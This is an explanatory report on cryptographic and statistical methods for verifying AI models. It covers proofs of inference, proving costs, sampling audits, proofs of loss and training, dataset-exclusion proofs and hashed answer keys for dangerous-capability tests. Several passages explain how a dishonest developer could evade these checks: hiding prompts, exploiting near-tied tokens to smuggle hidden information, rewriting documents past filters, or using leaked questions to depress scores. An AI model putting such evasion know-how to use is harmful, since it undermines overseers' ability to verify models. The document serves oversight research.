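| FlashProve-Next | A random sample of steps | Ordinary floating-point | Yes by design, though Song's newest version lacks a full proof of this |

### Where an answer came from, and whether it is right

A proof of inference shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is correct. If a model outputs a reaction yield of 80% when the true figure is 8%, the proof that it produced that output will still be valid.

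Knowing which model produced an answer is still useful to an overseer. An evaluator could test a model under a published commitment, and the company could later prove that its replies to customers came from the same weights. This proof would replace one assurance that the public now has to take on trust. It would not cover safeguards outside the weights, such as the filters that separate Fable from Mythos.

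These proofs hide the weights, but the usual verifier is a customer who already has the prompt and the reply. To check a hazardous reply without reading it, an overseer would need the proof's statement to contain only a commitment to the reply. Song's design already handles hidden instructions and the model's private reasoning in roughly this way. A developer could then combine the proof with a checking program like those used to verify software attacks, to show that a model it had committed to wrote a secret program that breaks into a certain system.

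In such a proof, the overseer would have to choose the prompt, or at least see it. If the developer could hide the prompt completely, it could paste in a finished attack and ask the model to repeat it. The proof would be valid and the attack would work, but a human might have written the attack.

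## What do these proofs cost?

Producing a proof of inference takes much more computing than running the model. Until recently, this made such proofs practical only for small models. ZKML, a system from 2024, took 67 minutes to prove a run of GPT-2. For a model with 13 billion parameters, zkLLM, from the same year, took 986 seconds to make the commitment and then 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (running a text through the model once). In 2025 ZKTorch, a compiler that turns ordinary model code into proofs, needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model can produce a token in a fraction of a second, so the proof took thousands of times longer.

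Newer systems are much faster. *DeepProve* proves 512 tokens of GPT-2 in 7.6 minutes on a server without a GPU. The open-source system VerInf produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model that Anthropic later used to test FlashProve, but Constantin reports that 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced a prover for Google's Gemma 4 31B. FlashProve followed in November and proves about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

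| Date | System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Prover's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ZKML | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | 67 minutes | – | – | – |
| 2024 | zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds per forward pass | under 200 kB | – | One GPU |
| 2025 | ZKTorch | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | – | – | – |
| 2026 | DeepProve | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | 7.6 minutes for 512 tokens | 10.7 MiB | 1.3 seconds | 24-core server, 504 GB of memory |
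| By November 2026 | VerInf | 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine |
| August 2026 | Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second on a 16K-token text | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds | One H100 |
| November 2026 | FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds | One H100, 290 GB of main memory |

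The systems proved different amounts of text on different machines, so small differences in the table mean little. 孙 (2026) gives this warning about VerInf in particular in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese news article about FlashProve's technical report. FlashProve was more than 5,000 times faster per token than VerInf, but it ran on an H100, which is much more powerful than VerInf's DGX Spark, and it was working on 24 requests at once. On a single request, FlashProve takes 58 seconds, about 900 times faster than VerInf. Proof size depends much less on the machine, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

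### Is it still thousands of times slower?

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting about verifying AI, says these proofs have historically been "many orders of magnitude slower" than inference, but that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible "in coming years". As recently as May, *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey, listed a proving time of about 15 minutes for zkLLM on a 13-billion-parameter model. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, just under two orders of magnitude. Proofs of inference are therefore no longer thousands of times slower than inference, at least for short texts.

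孙 explains that this range compares FlashProve only with prefill, the part of answering a request in which the model reads the prompt. Anthropic made this comparison on eight H100s running vLLM, a common program for serving models. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per request as prefill, or about 94 times when vLLM was under the heaviest load tested. GPUs read prompts more efficiently than they write replies, so the ratio should be lower when proving is compared with all the GPU time needed to produce a long reply.

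Proving every request would still be far too expensive. For each GPU a company uses to read prompts, it would need at least 70 others to generate the proofs. Proving even one request in a hundred would take almost as much GPU time as reading all hundred prompts.

Proving requests in batches takes much less computing per request. Razzaq reports that FlashProve handles 17 tokens a second for one request and 111 for a batch of 24. The requests in a batch share the data that tie the proofs to the committed weights, so the prover does that work only once. A batch of 64 reaches 123 tokens a second, but Anthropic warns that this is unreliable on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. An auditor with a thousand questions can easily fill batches, but a customer who wants one reply checked immediately has to wait about a minute and use six times as much computing.

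The commitment adds little time. It takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, enough to keep a single H100 busy for nearly five years. A company with a thousand H100s would process that many requests in less than two days and then need a new commitment.

### The limits that remain

FlashProve's most serious limit is that the prompt and reply together cannot exceed 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. That is enough for a multiple-choice question but not for a long technical answer, let alone an agent's work on a computer network.

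The model also has to be the integer version described earlier, which Anthropic made from publicly available 4-bit weights. If the company serves a more precise version, the auditor has to run the whole test on both versions, though only one run needs proofs.

The 290 GB of main memory is less of an obstacle for a large company than for an outside researcher. The person who checks the proof needs no GPU. Pogorelec reports that checking takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so a laptop may be enough.

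The proof also arrives after the reply. 孙 points out that a user may therefore receive a malicious reply before discovering the tampering, and that nobody can take back leaked information. An overseer can use FlashProve to find out that a company served an unapproved model last week, but not to stop a dangerous answer from going out.

Attestable's figures suggest that longer texts are possible. Its proofs are smaller and faster to check than FlashProve's, and its prover accepts 16K tokens, 16 times as many. That is still only a sixteenth of Gemma 4 31B's context window. Attestable also calls the figures "alpha results", and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company's announcement omits the proof system and the prover's memory requirements. Without knowing the proof system, an outsider cannot judge whether the proofs are sound.

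### One token or the whole reply

The work needed to prove a long answer depends on whether the proof covers the whole answer or only one token. The main test in FlashProve's technical report used the default setting, which checks only one token. The figure of 110 tokens a second therefore counts all the text in the window, most of which is the prompt, rather than proved tokens of the reply.

If an overseer needed a separate proof for every token, proving long answers would take an impractical amount of GPU time. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 9.3 seconds of GPU time in a full batch. At that rate, the 500 proofs for a 500-token answer would take about 78 minutes.

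That isn't necessary. Anthropic's researchers also tested checking every token of a reply, and 孙 reports that it took no measurable extra time. The prover has to run the whole text through the model anyway, which produces the model's ranking at every position. A 500-token answer that fits in the window with its prompt therefore takes the same 9.3 seconds as a single letter. Counting only reply tokens, the speed was about 39 tokens a second, which implies that the replies filled a little over a third of the window. However, the overseer has to accept the looser standard that FlashProve applies to whole replies.

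### A thousand multiple-choice questions

Suppose an overseer wants proof of a model's answers to a thousand multiple-choice questions, each using the full 1,024 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, the proving time is

1,000 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 9,300 seconds,

or about 2.6 GPU-hours. If a suitable machine costs $3 an hour (an assumed price), that comes to about $8. Making the commitment adds another 39 minutes. Running the model on the same questions without proofs would take only about two minutes of GPU time, but for an audit that might decide whether a company can release a model, $8 is nothing.

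The thousand proofs take up 18.8 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Checking them one after another on a single machine would take the overseer 4.7 hours, longer than the company spent making them. But a single check runs only slightly faster on 24 threads than on one, so the overseer could give each thread its own proof. If the threads don't slow each other down, all the checks would then take about 15 minutes.

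This price is for a model that answers immediately with a single letter. Current models usually do better on difficult questions if they reason in writing first, so a test that prevents this may make a dangerous model look safe. Any reasoning has to fit in the same 1,024 tokens as the question. The cheap audit is therefore possible now, but it would elicit the model's abilities poorly, which could make the result close to worthless as evidence that a model *cannot* do something.

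The example also covers only the model's answers. Keeping the questions and the answer key secret, and proving the final score, would add to the cost.

### A long agent task

Suppose an agent reads and writes 200,000 tokens while trying to break into a test network. No system in the table has proved a text of that length. At FlashProve's speed on short texts, the proof would take about half an hour, but it would actually take longer because attention requires more work per token as the text grows.

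Attestable's figures give a rough idea of how much more. Its prover handles 77 tokens a second on four texts of 4K tokens each, and 53 a second on one text of 16K tokens. If the extra time per token grows in proportion to the length *n*, these two speeds fit

time per token ≈ 0.011 + 0.00000048 × *n* seconds.

This works out to 0.107 seconds per token, or about six GPU-hours for the 200,000-token task. A thousand such tasks would take about 6,000 GPU-hours and cost around $18,000 at the same assumed price. That is affordable for a company that trains frontier models, but probably not for a small evaluator.

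This estimate extrapolates from two data points to a text 12 times longer than the longest one tested, so it could easily be off by several times. The prover might also run out of memory long before it finished. For a single text of a million tokens, the formula gives almost six days, because the total attention work grows with the square of the length. Splitting the same tokens into five separate texts would reduce that to about 30 hours.

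Anthropic has suggested a use for such proofs that matters for claims of inability. Before releasing new code, a company could prove that a certain model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it and found none. Using windows of 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would need about 2.5 GPU-hours if prompts count towards the million, or about seven if only the model's replies count. That amount of computation seems reasonable, but a model that can see only 750 words at a time would miss most flaws that involve several parts of a program. An overseer would learn how much effort the company had made, but should not treat that effort as a serious search until the context limit is much higher.

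### Proving a random sample

An overseer can avoid most of the proving work by asking for proofs of only some answers. The company runs the whole test and publishes a commitment to every prompt and answer. The overseer then picks answers at random, and the company has to prove each one. If it cannot, the overseer treats that answer as false.

If a fraction *f* of the answers is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one of them is

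1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of the answers are false, checking 300 randomly chosen answers has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one false answer. The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so 300 checks work as well for a million answers as for ten thousand. Proving 300 answers takes about 47 minutes of GPU time and produces 5.6 GB of proofs, which take 85 minutes to verify one after another. Proving all million answers would take about 2,600 GPU-hours.

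With only a thousand answers, sampling saves less work because the overseer still has to check almost a third of them. The chance of success is slightly higher, about 97%, because the overseer never picks the same answer twice.

The company must not be able to predict or influence the selection. If a hash of the commitment determined the sample, as in the Fiat-Shamir step, a company with a 5% chance of escaping detection could privately try different commitments and find a favourable sample after about 20 tries. The overseer should pick the sample after receiving the commitment, or use a source of randomness that neither side controls.

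Sampling works well for claims about a score. Suppose the pass mark is 50% and the company reports that its model got 48%. If the model really reached 50%, the company must have falsified at least 2% of the answers, and 300 random checks would catch at least one of them with a probability of 99.8%. The closer the reported score is to the pass mark, the more checks the overseer needs, because fewer false answers are enough to change the outcome.

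Sampling works badly when a single answer matters. If a company hides one dangerous answer among a thousand, 300 random checks have a 70% chance of missing it, and among a million answers they would almost certainly miss it. In a large test where a fraction *f* of the answers are false, an overseer needs about 3/*f* checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one, or 3,000 checks if one answer in a thousand is false. An overseer looking for a single working recipe has to check 95% of all the answers for the same chance of finding it, so sampling saves little work.

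### Running the model again

A party that already has the weights can check a reply without a proof by rerunning the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this kind of recomputation as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. For the thousand multiple-choice questions, recomputation takes roughly two minutes of GPU time instead of 2.6 hours.

The rounding described in the previous section can make a rerun differ from the original reply even when the company is honest. DiFR, a method that Adam Karvonen and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures how far the reply differs from the rerun. The company and the checker agree on the random seed, so the checker knows which token the model should have picked at every position. Rounding errors change the choice only when two tokens are almost tied. A reply from a cheaper model, or from the same model with coarser weights, differs from the rerun more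 often and by more, and the difference becomes obvious over a long enough reply.

DiFR works with ordinary floating-point models and adds almost nothing to the company's costs, since the reply itself is the evidence. But that evidence is statistical, so a dishonest company can still choose between tokens that are nearly tied, and it could use those choices to smuggle out a small amount of hidden information. Checks of this kind can limit the leak but not stop it entirely. Engineers can remove most of this freedom to choose by making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, which slows the model by between a negligible amount and about 20%. If the checker has the same set-up, the rerun should then match exactly.

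An overseer who reruns the model to check a claim mostly gives up secrecy. The overseer needs the weights, the prompts and the replies, and so holds the developer's most valuable secret as well as any dangerous answers. That doesn't matter for an open model with harmless replies, and recomputation is clearly the better choice there. For a frontier model that may be able to help with weapons, recomputation creates another place from which someone could steal all of this material, unless the rerun takes place in a secure enclave.

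Blockchain projects use a variation that dcolley lists as opML, in which a result stands unless somebody challenges it. Normally nobody has to prove anything, so there is very little overhead. But unlike a zero-knowledge proof, opML relies on at least one honest party to rerun the computation and challenge the result if it is wrong, and that party also needs the weights.

### Lighter cryptographic checks

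Other methods from 2026 keep some of the cryptography but accept a weaker guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) starts from techniques that let a company run a model on a prompt it cannot read. In one of its protocols, the user adds "sentinel" tokens at random positions in the prompt and changes the attention mask (the rule for which tokens can influence which others). If the company cannot tell the sentinels from the real prompt, it cannot process the sentinels properly while taking shortcuts on the rest.

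Another of its protocols uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work on pieces of a secret that none of them can read alone. For one forward pass of Llama-2-7B, this was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method available for comparison. That comparison dates from February, nine months before FlashProve, so the advantage may be gone. The protocol also protects the prompt, which may matter more than speed to an evaluator with a hidden test. But the evaluator has to trust that the computers holding the pieces do not pool them.

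Commit-and-audit designs are another option for models with public weights. The company serves replies with its usual software and commits to a record of the computation. A suspicious client can then demand parts of that record and check them on an ordinary processor. The company does little extra work unless someone asks for an audit, and each client chooses how many replies to audit. But the client's checks use the public weights, so these designs don't directly help an overseer of a developer that keeps its weights secret.

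## What can be proved about a model's weights and training?

Some claims are about the model itself rather than a particular answer. A developer may claim that its product has the same weights as the model the auditors examined, that the model predicts certain text well or badly, that it was trained by a stated procedure, or that its training data left out a dangerous subject. These claims get harder to prove in roughly that order.

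### The same weights

Suppose a developer publishes one commitment when auditors test a model and another when it releases the product. With some commitment schemes, it is very cheap to prove that both contain the same weights. A Pedersen commitment, for example, hides the numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on as

*C* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + ρ*h*,

where *g*₁, *g*₂, … and *h* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and ρ is a random number. A second commitment to the same weights uses a new random number, ρ′. Subtracting one from the other gives

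*C* − *C*′ = (ρ − ρ′)*h*.

The developer reveals ρ − ρ′, and the overseer checks the equation. Because ρ − ρ′ is random, the overseer learns nothing about the weights from it. If the weights differed, the developer could pass the check only by finding a hidden relation between the public points, which is as hard as computing discrete logarithms on the curve.

The check fails if even one weight has changed slightly, so it would fail if used to compare the released Mythos 5.1 with the earlier version that the weapons experts mostly tested. Anthropic would have had to prove how the earlier version became the released one, which is a claim about training.

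The overseer also needs to know that customers get the committed model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that nothing verified that a company served the updated version of a model after deleting data from it. Proofs of inference can now verify which model was served for short texts, if they use the same commitment.

### A stated loss on chosen text

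A model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, given the preceding tokens. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and 1/100 gives 4.61. The loss on the whole text is the sum or average over its tokens.

Researchers began with accuracy on images. Kang (2023), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proved the output of an image classifier whose five best guesses included the right label 79% of the time, and designed a protocol for verifying a model's accuracy. In October 2026 Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, described a similar approach for language models. It works like this:

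1. The auditor chooses a scoring formula, such as the loss, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer turns the model's architecture and the formula into equations, and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them once, states the score and commits to the intermediate results.
5. The developer uses sumcheck and lookups to prove each layer, working back from the score to the texts.
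6. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score is in the range.

The relation is

*v* = *L*(*f*(θ, *S*)),

where θ is the hidden weights, *S* the texts, *f* the model's architecture, *L* the scoring formula and *v* the score. The texts, the architecture, the formula, the score and the commitment are all public.

The developer commits before seeing the texts so that it cannot train the model on them. This works only if the texts are new to the developer. If the auditor takes them from a public benchmark, the model may already have been trained on them.

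The proof covers one forward pass and no training, so proving takes the same time however long the model was trained. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU. Checking takes less than half a second, and the proof is about 17 to 20 MiB. Of the 14 model configurations they studied, with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, the largest took 131 seconds, only about eight times as long as the smallest.

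Making the commitment takes longer, but the developer can reuse it in later audits. It takes 138 to 206 seconds for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and about half an hour for 13 billion parameters.

These times are estimates, because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the results. They did not report a complete proof for a real model, which might take longer.

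Like Google's Groth16 proof, the system relies on elliptic curves for soundness but not for secrecy.

### Proving that a model has forgotten a subject

Suppose a developer has retrained a 13-billion-parameter model to forget how to make a certain toxin, and an auditor has a 512-token procedure for making it. The developer commits to the weights from before and after the retraining. The auditor then sends the procedure, and the developer proves both models' losses on it. If the average loss rises from 0.7 to 3.0, the typical probability of each token has fallen from about 50% to 5%.

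The auditor should also ask for the losses on a harmless text of the same kind, such as a procedure for making a common painkiller. Otherwise the developer could pass with a broken model, such as one that gives the same probability to each of 128,000 possible tokens and so has a loss of 11.8 on any text. By Liang and colleagues' estimates, the four proofs would take about nine minutes and the two commitments about an hour.

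The developer needs the dangerous text to run the model, and the auditor needs it to check the proof, because the text is part of the public statement. The proof therefore keeps the developer's weights secret but not the hazardous knowledge. If the developer did not already have the procedure, the audit also reveals it to them.

The text can stay hidden from everyone else. The parties could move it into the witness and put only a commitment to it in the statement. Another government could then check the proof without reading the procedure, but it would need some assurance that the hidden text is a real procedure, since random words would also produce a high loss. An expert who had read the procedure could provide that assurance by signing the commitment. Hiding the text from the developer too is much harder, because someone has to run secret weights on a secret text.

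The exact loss can leak information too. An auditor could send two versions of a procedure that differ in one temperature. The loss is usually lower on the version to which the model assigns a higher probability, so repeated tests could extract details that the model would refuse to give in a conversation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a related test that uses token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data. The test reveals only whether the hidden score is above a threshold. An overseer could likewise reveal only whether the loss is above a threshold, and also limit how many texts the auditor can test.

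### What a high loss means

An average can hide the few tokens that matter. Suppose a procedure has 100 tokens, of which 95 are ordinary words and five are critical details such as temperatures. The table shows how three imaginary models might do.

| Model | Probability of each ordinary token | Probability of each critical token | Average loss, all tokens | Average loss, critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
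| Knows the details | 50% | 90% | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Has forgotten the details | 50% | 1% | 0.89 | 4.61 |
| Knows the details but expects different wording | 30% | 90% | 1.15 | 0.11 |

The model with the highest average loss still predicts every critical detail correctly, so an auditor who relied on average loss could wrongly conclude that it lacks the hazardous knowledge. The scoring formula in zkLLMPoT lets the auditor avoid this mistake by counting only the critical tokens.

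A high loss shows that the committed model is unlikely to reproduce this text word for word. The fall in probability after retraining is some evidence that the retraining had an effect. But the model may still know the procedure in different words or another language, or be able to work it out from general chemistry. Someone who stole the weights might also restore the knowledge with a little more training.

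*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, distinguishes tests of a model's behaviour from tests of its parameters. Measuring the loss on one text tests only one kind of behaviour on that text. Testing the model on many texts, paraphrases and direct questions would give better evidence, but it still wouldn't prove that the model lacks the capability.

A low loss doesn't prove that the developer trained on the text either. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that proof requires knowing how often the test would give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the text. Nobody can measure that without retraining a large model without the text. Proof of training matters in a copyright case, but less to an overseer worried about weapons, because a model that can predict a working recipe is dangerous however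 it learned to.

### Proving every step of training

Training starts with initial weights and changes them over many steps. In each step, the model makes predictions for a small batch of data in a forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and the developer's software moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

Take a model with one weight, *w* = 2, that predicts *wx*. The training example has *x* = 3 and the correct answer is 9, so the model predicts 6 and its squared error is 9. The slope of the squared error is 2*x*(*wx* − 9) = −18. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is

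*w*′ = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18,

and the model now predicts 6.54. A zero-knowledge proof can show that this equation holds while hiding *x*, the answer and both weights.

A full proof has to connect the initial weights to the final ones through every training step. Each step starts from the previous step's result, and no known formula computes the final weights directly from the initial ones. A developer who left one step out of the proof could substitute any weights at that point. Proving the training itself therefore takes computation for every step, and each step includes a backward pass and a weight update as well as a forward pass.

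Sanjam Garg and colleagues published some of the first practical zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023. The proofs covered logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs to estimate one probability. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that on a 4 GB dataset the proof took about 4,000 times as much computing as the training.

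ZkAudit extended this to small neural networks. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe these stages:

1. The developer commits to every item in the training data.
2. A source of randomness that the developer cannot control decides the order in which training uses the items.
3. The developer proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for each batch.
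4. The developer publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a program, and the developer proves the result of running it on the same hidden data and weights.

Randomly ordering the training data prevents an attack in which a developer arranges harmless data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour. In whole-number arithmetic, the updates to the weights are often so small that rounding down loses them. Rounding to the nearest value instead raised the accuracy of some image models by about ten percentage points.

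For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, one training step on one image took 328 seconds to prove at the highest precision. At that rate, proving a single pass through a dataset of 1,020 flower pictures would take almost four days.

Proving each step of a model's training is slow. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a step-by-step proof of a full VGG-11 training run would take 118,671 hours, more than 13 years. The paper's method instead proves, in 89 minutes, how much small changes to the finished model's weights affect its loss. Experiments in the paper suggest that this predicts how well a model will do on new data, but it doesn't show how the developer trained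 the model.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved steps of LoRA fine-tuning for language models. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. For the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, proving a step on one text took 249 seconds, plus 554 seconds for commitments. A thousand such steps would take more than nine days. That seems practical for a company that wants to link a tested model to a released one, although real fine-tuning uses many texts per step.

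| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others, 2023 | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | A training run | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 for the commitment | 30 seconds |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | 3.5 million parameters | One step on one image | 328 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Kaizen, 2024 | 10 million parameters | One step | 882 seconds, plus 218 for the commitment | 0.13 seconds |
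| zkLoRA, 2025 | 13 billion parameters | One fine-tuning step on one text | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 13 billion parameters | One evaluation of a finished model | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour for the reusable commitment | Under 0.5 seconds |

### Is zkLLMPoT a proof of training?

*ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of another kind of model, gives the usual definition. The developer must prove that it knows a dataset *D* and a model *M* for which

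*M* = Train(*D*),

where Train is a stated procedure. zkLLMPoT proves nothing of the kind. A developer could steal the weights, or train them on a library of weapon recipes, and still produce a valid proof of the same score. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their relation leaves out the training steps and the private training data, and describe the result as a certificate of the outcome.

"Proof of loss" would be a better name. The relation is a proof of inference with a scoring formula at the end, so other provers could probably be adapted to it, including FlashProve, which already handles a much larger model.

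*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) makes a good argument for proving the outcome of training rather than the procedure. A developer who chooses the random seed can bias a model while following the procedure exactly, so the paper's method proves that the finished model is close to the best possible one. The method works only for problems with a single best solution that a verifier can recognize, which excludes training a language model. Proving that a language model has a low loss on chosen texts gives a much weaker guarantee, because the model may behave badly on everything else.

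### Could anyone prove a frontier training run?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports researcher Yonadav Shavit's view that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for large training runs. Shavit proposed that the two sides agree on a neutral computing cluster and check the training there. They would have to trust that cluster with the data and weights.

Newer provers make the cryptographic option look less impractical. At FlashProve's 110 tokens a second, proving one forward pass over 10 trillion tokens (an assumed size for a large training set) would take about 2,900 GPU-years, or 11 days on 100,000 GPUs. The real figure might be several times higher, because training also includes a backward pass and needs more precise arithmetic than FlashProve uses. Proving a training run would still take far more computation than the training itself, and nobody has demonstrated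 a prover that can do it.

Checking a random sample of training steps takes much less computation than checking every step. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the training software record fingerprints of the weights and data at every update, in a signed log that nobody can edit unnoticed. The software replays about 1% of the updates to check that they follow from the recorded data. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower.

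Like sampling answers, this catches widespread cheating much better than a single false entry. If the developer slips a few dangerous documents into one update, the replays have a 99% chance of missing them. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, which is a much weaker basis for trust than a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier also needs the final weights, so the method doesn't suit an overseer of a closed model.

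### What the dataset contains

Once a developer has committed to a dataset, it can prove facts about its contents. Policharla mentions statistical properties, such as whether the data represent different groups. For hazardous knowledge, the most useful claim is that the dataset does not contain certain documents.

One way to prove that a document was not in the training data starts with hashing every training document and sorting the hashes. Suppose the sorted list contains 12, 31, 58 and 90, and the overseer asks about a document whose hash is 40. The developer proves that 31 and 58 are next to each other in the list, so 40 is not in it. A zero-knowledge version also hides the neighbouring values.

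The developer must also prove that it trained on this dataset, because otherwise it could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) combines the two proofs. The developer first proves that a record is absent from the dataset using private set intersection, which finds the items two lists share without revealing the others. It then proves that it computed the training log correctly from the same dataset.

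The list of forbidden documents may be dangerous, since an attacker could use it to decide what to read. Sharma's (2026) master's thesis at TU Delft, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, suggests a way to hide it. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records, and an auditor learns which training samples match them without seeing either side's data. An overseer could use a secret list of dangerous documents in place of the bank's records.

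Each check adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds, so a billion documents would need about 20 terabytes and 52 days on one processor. The design handles only simple models so far. It also uses separate commitments to the data for the training proof and the matching, and nothing yet proves that both contain the same data, which is an important gap.

Developers can also prove that they have removed data from an existing model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) keeps a list of deleted records and proves at each update that none of them has returned. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) can also switch off selected features or whole classes of data in the training proof. But *ZK-APEX* (2025) warns that a model can still contain the information even when the proof of removal appears valid. *zkUnlearner* includes defences against such forgeries.

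### Why excluding a document does not exclude a subject

An exact match is easy to avoid. Changing one comma changes the hash, so the dataset could contain a lightly edited copy of every forbidden text and the proof would still be valid. Translations, summaries and lecture notes would also go undetected. Even an honest developer may have several versions of the same document without knowing it.

A similarity test catches more than a search for identical files. In a copyright audit with ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compared numerical features extracted from pictures to prove that each picture in the flower dataset was sufficiently different from a copyright holder's picture. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per picture. At that price, auditing a billion documents would cost around $100 million, though newer provers should be cheaper.

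To exclude a whole subject, the developer would need a program that decides what each document is about. Suppose 10,000 documents in the dataset concern a dangerous subject and the program recognizes 99% of them. The developer removes those and proves that the program finds nothing in what remains. The proof is valid, but the dataset still contains 100 documents on the subject. A dishonest developer could keep more of them by rewriting them until the program missed them, which is a reason to keep the program secret until the developer has committed to the dataset.

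Removing every document about a weapon from the training data may not stop a capable model from working out how to make it, because the model can combine facts from ordinary textbooks. Removing all of chemistry would make the model useless to chemists.

The proof must also cover the model's starting weights. ZkAudit lets a developer begin with a public pre-trained model, and LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights in place. In either case, proving that the new data are clean doesn't rule out hazardous knowledge in the original model. The same problem arises if another model wrote the training data, since that text may contain hazardous knowledge in a form that no filter would detect.

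## How can a model be tested on dangerous questions while each side keeps its secrets?

A clean training set does not show what a model can do, so an overseer still has to test the finished model, even though the questions and the weights usually belong to different organizations.

The people who write the questions have reason to worry about leaks even if the developer is honest. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and others that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. A leak raises the score on most tests, but a developer facing a dangerous-capability audit could use one to lower its model's score.

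Ideally, each party would see only this much:

| | Question writers | Model's owner | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | Yes | No | No |
| Weights | No | Yes | No |
| The model's replies | No | No | No |
| Verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The replies are the hardest part, because someone or something has to compare them with the key.

### Publishing the questions with a hashed answer key

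Bricman's scheme from 2023 treats test answers like website passwords. A hashed answer key is a set of answers that an auditor publishes only as one-way fingerprints. Anyone can test a guess against it, but nobody can read off the answers. The experts and the auditor make one in four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes every answer together with its question, and sends the auditor the questions and the hashes.
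2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops every question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

A developer can then run its model on the questions, hash the replies and count the matches. Neither the auditor nor the developer receives the experts' answers.

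The answers have to be exact, because a hash shows only whether two pieces of text are identical. If three experts wrote "acetone", "Acetone" and "propan-2-one", the three hashes would be different, and the auditor would throw the question out even though the experts all meant the same solvent. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name or its SMILES string, which represents a molecule's structure as a line of text. Hashing doesn't work for a twenty-step procedure, since no two people would word it identically. The scheme therefore tests whether a model knows certain facts, but not whether it can plan or troubleshoot, which may help an attacker more.

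The third step also drops any question that only one expert can answer. That makes the key more reliable, but it removes questions about some of the rarest knowledge, which may be what the overseer most wants to test for.

The answers must also be hard to guess. A commitment protects even a one-letter answer, because it contains a secret random string. A hashed answer key can't contain a secret, since everyone who takes the test has to be able to compute the hash. Bricman therefore uses a hash function that takes a lot of time and memory. With the settings in the paper, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute, or 1,440 a day.

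| The question asks for | Candidates | Time to try them all on one core | On 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
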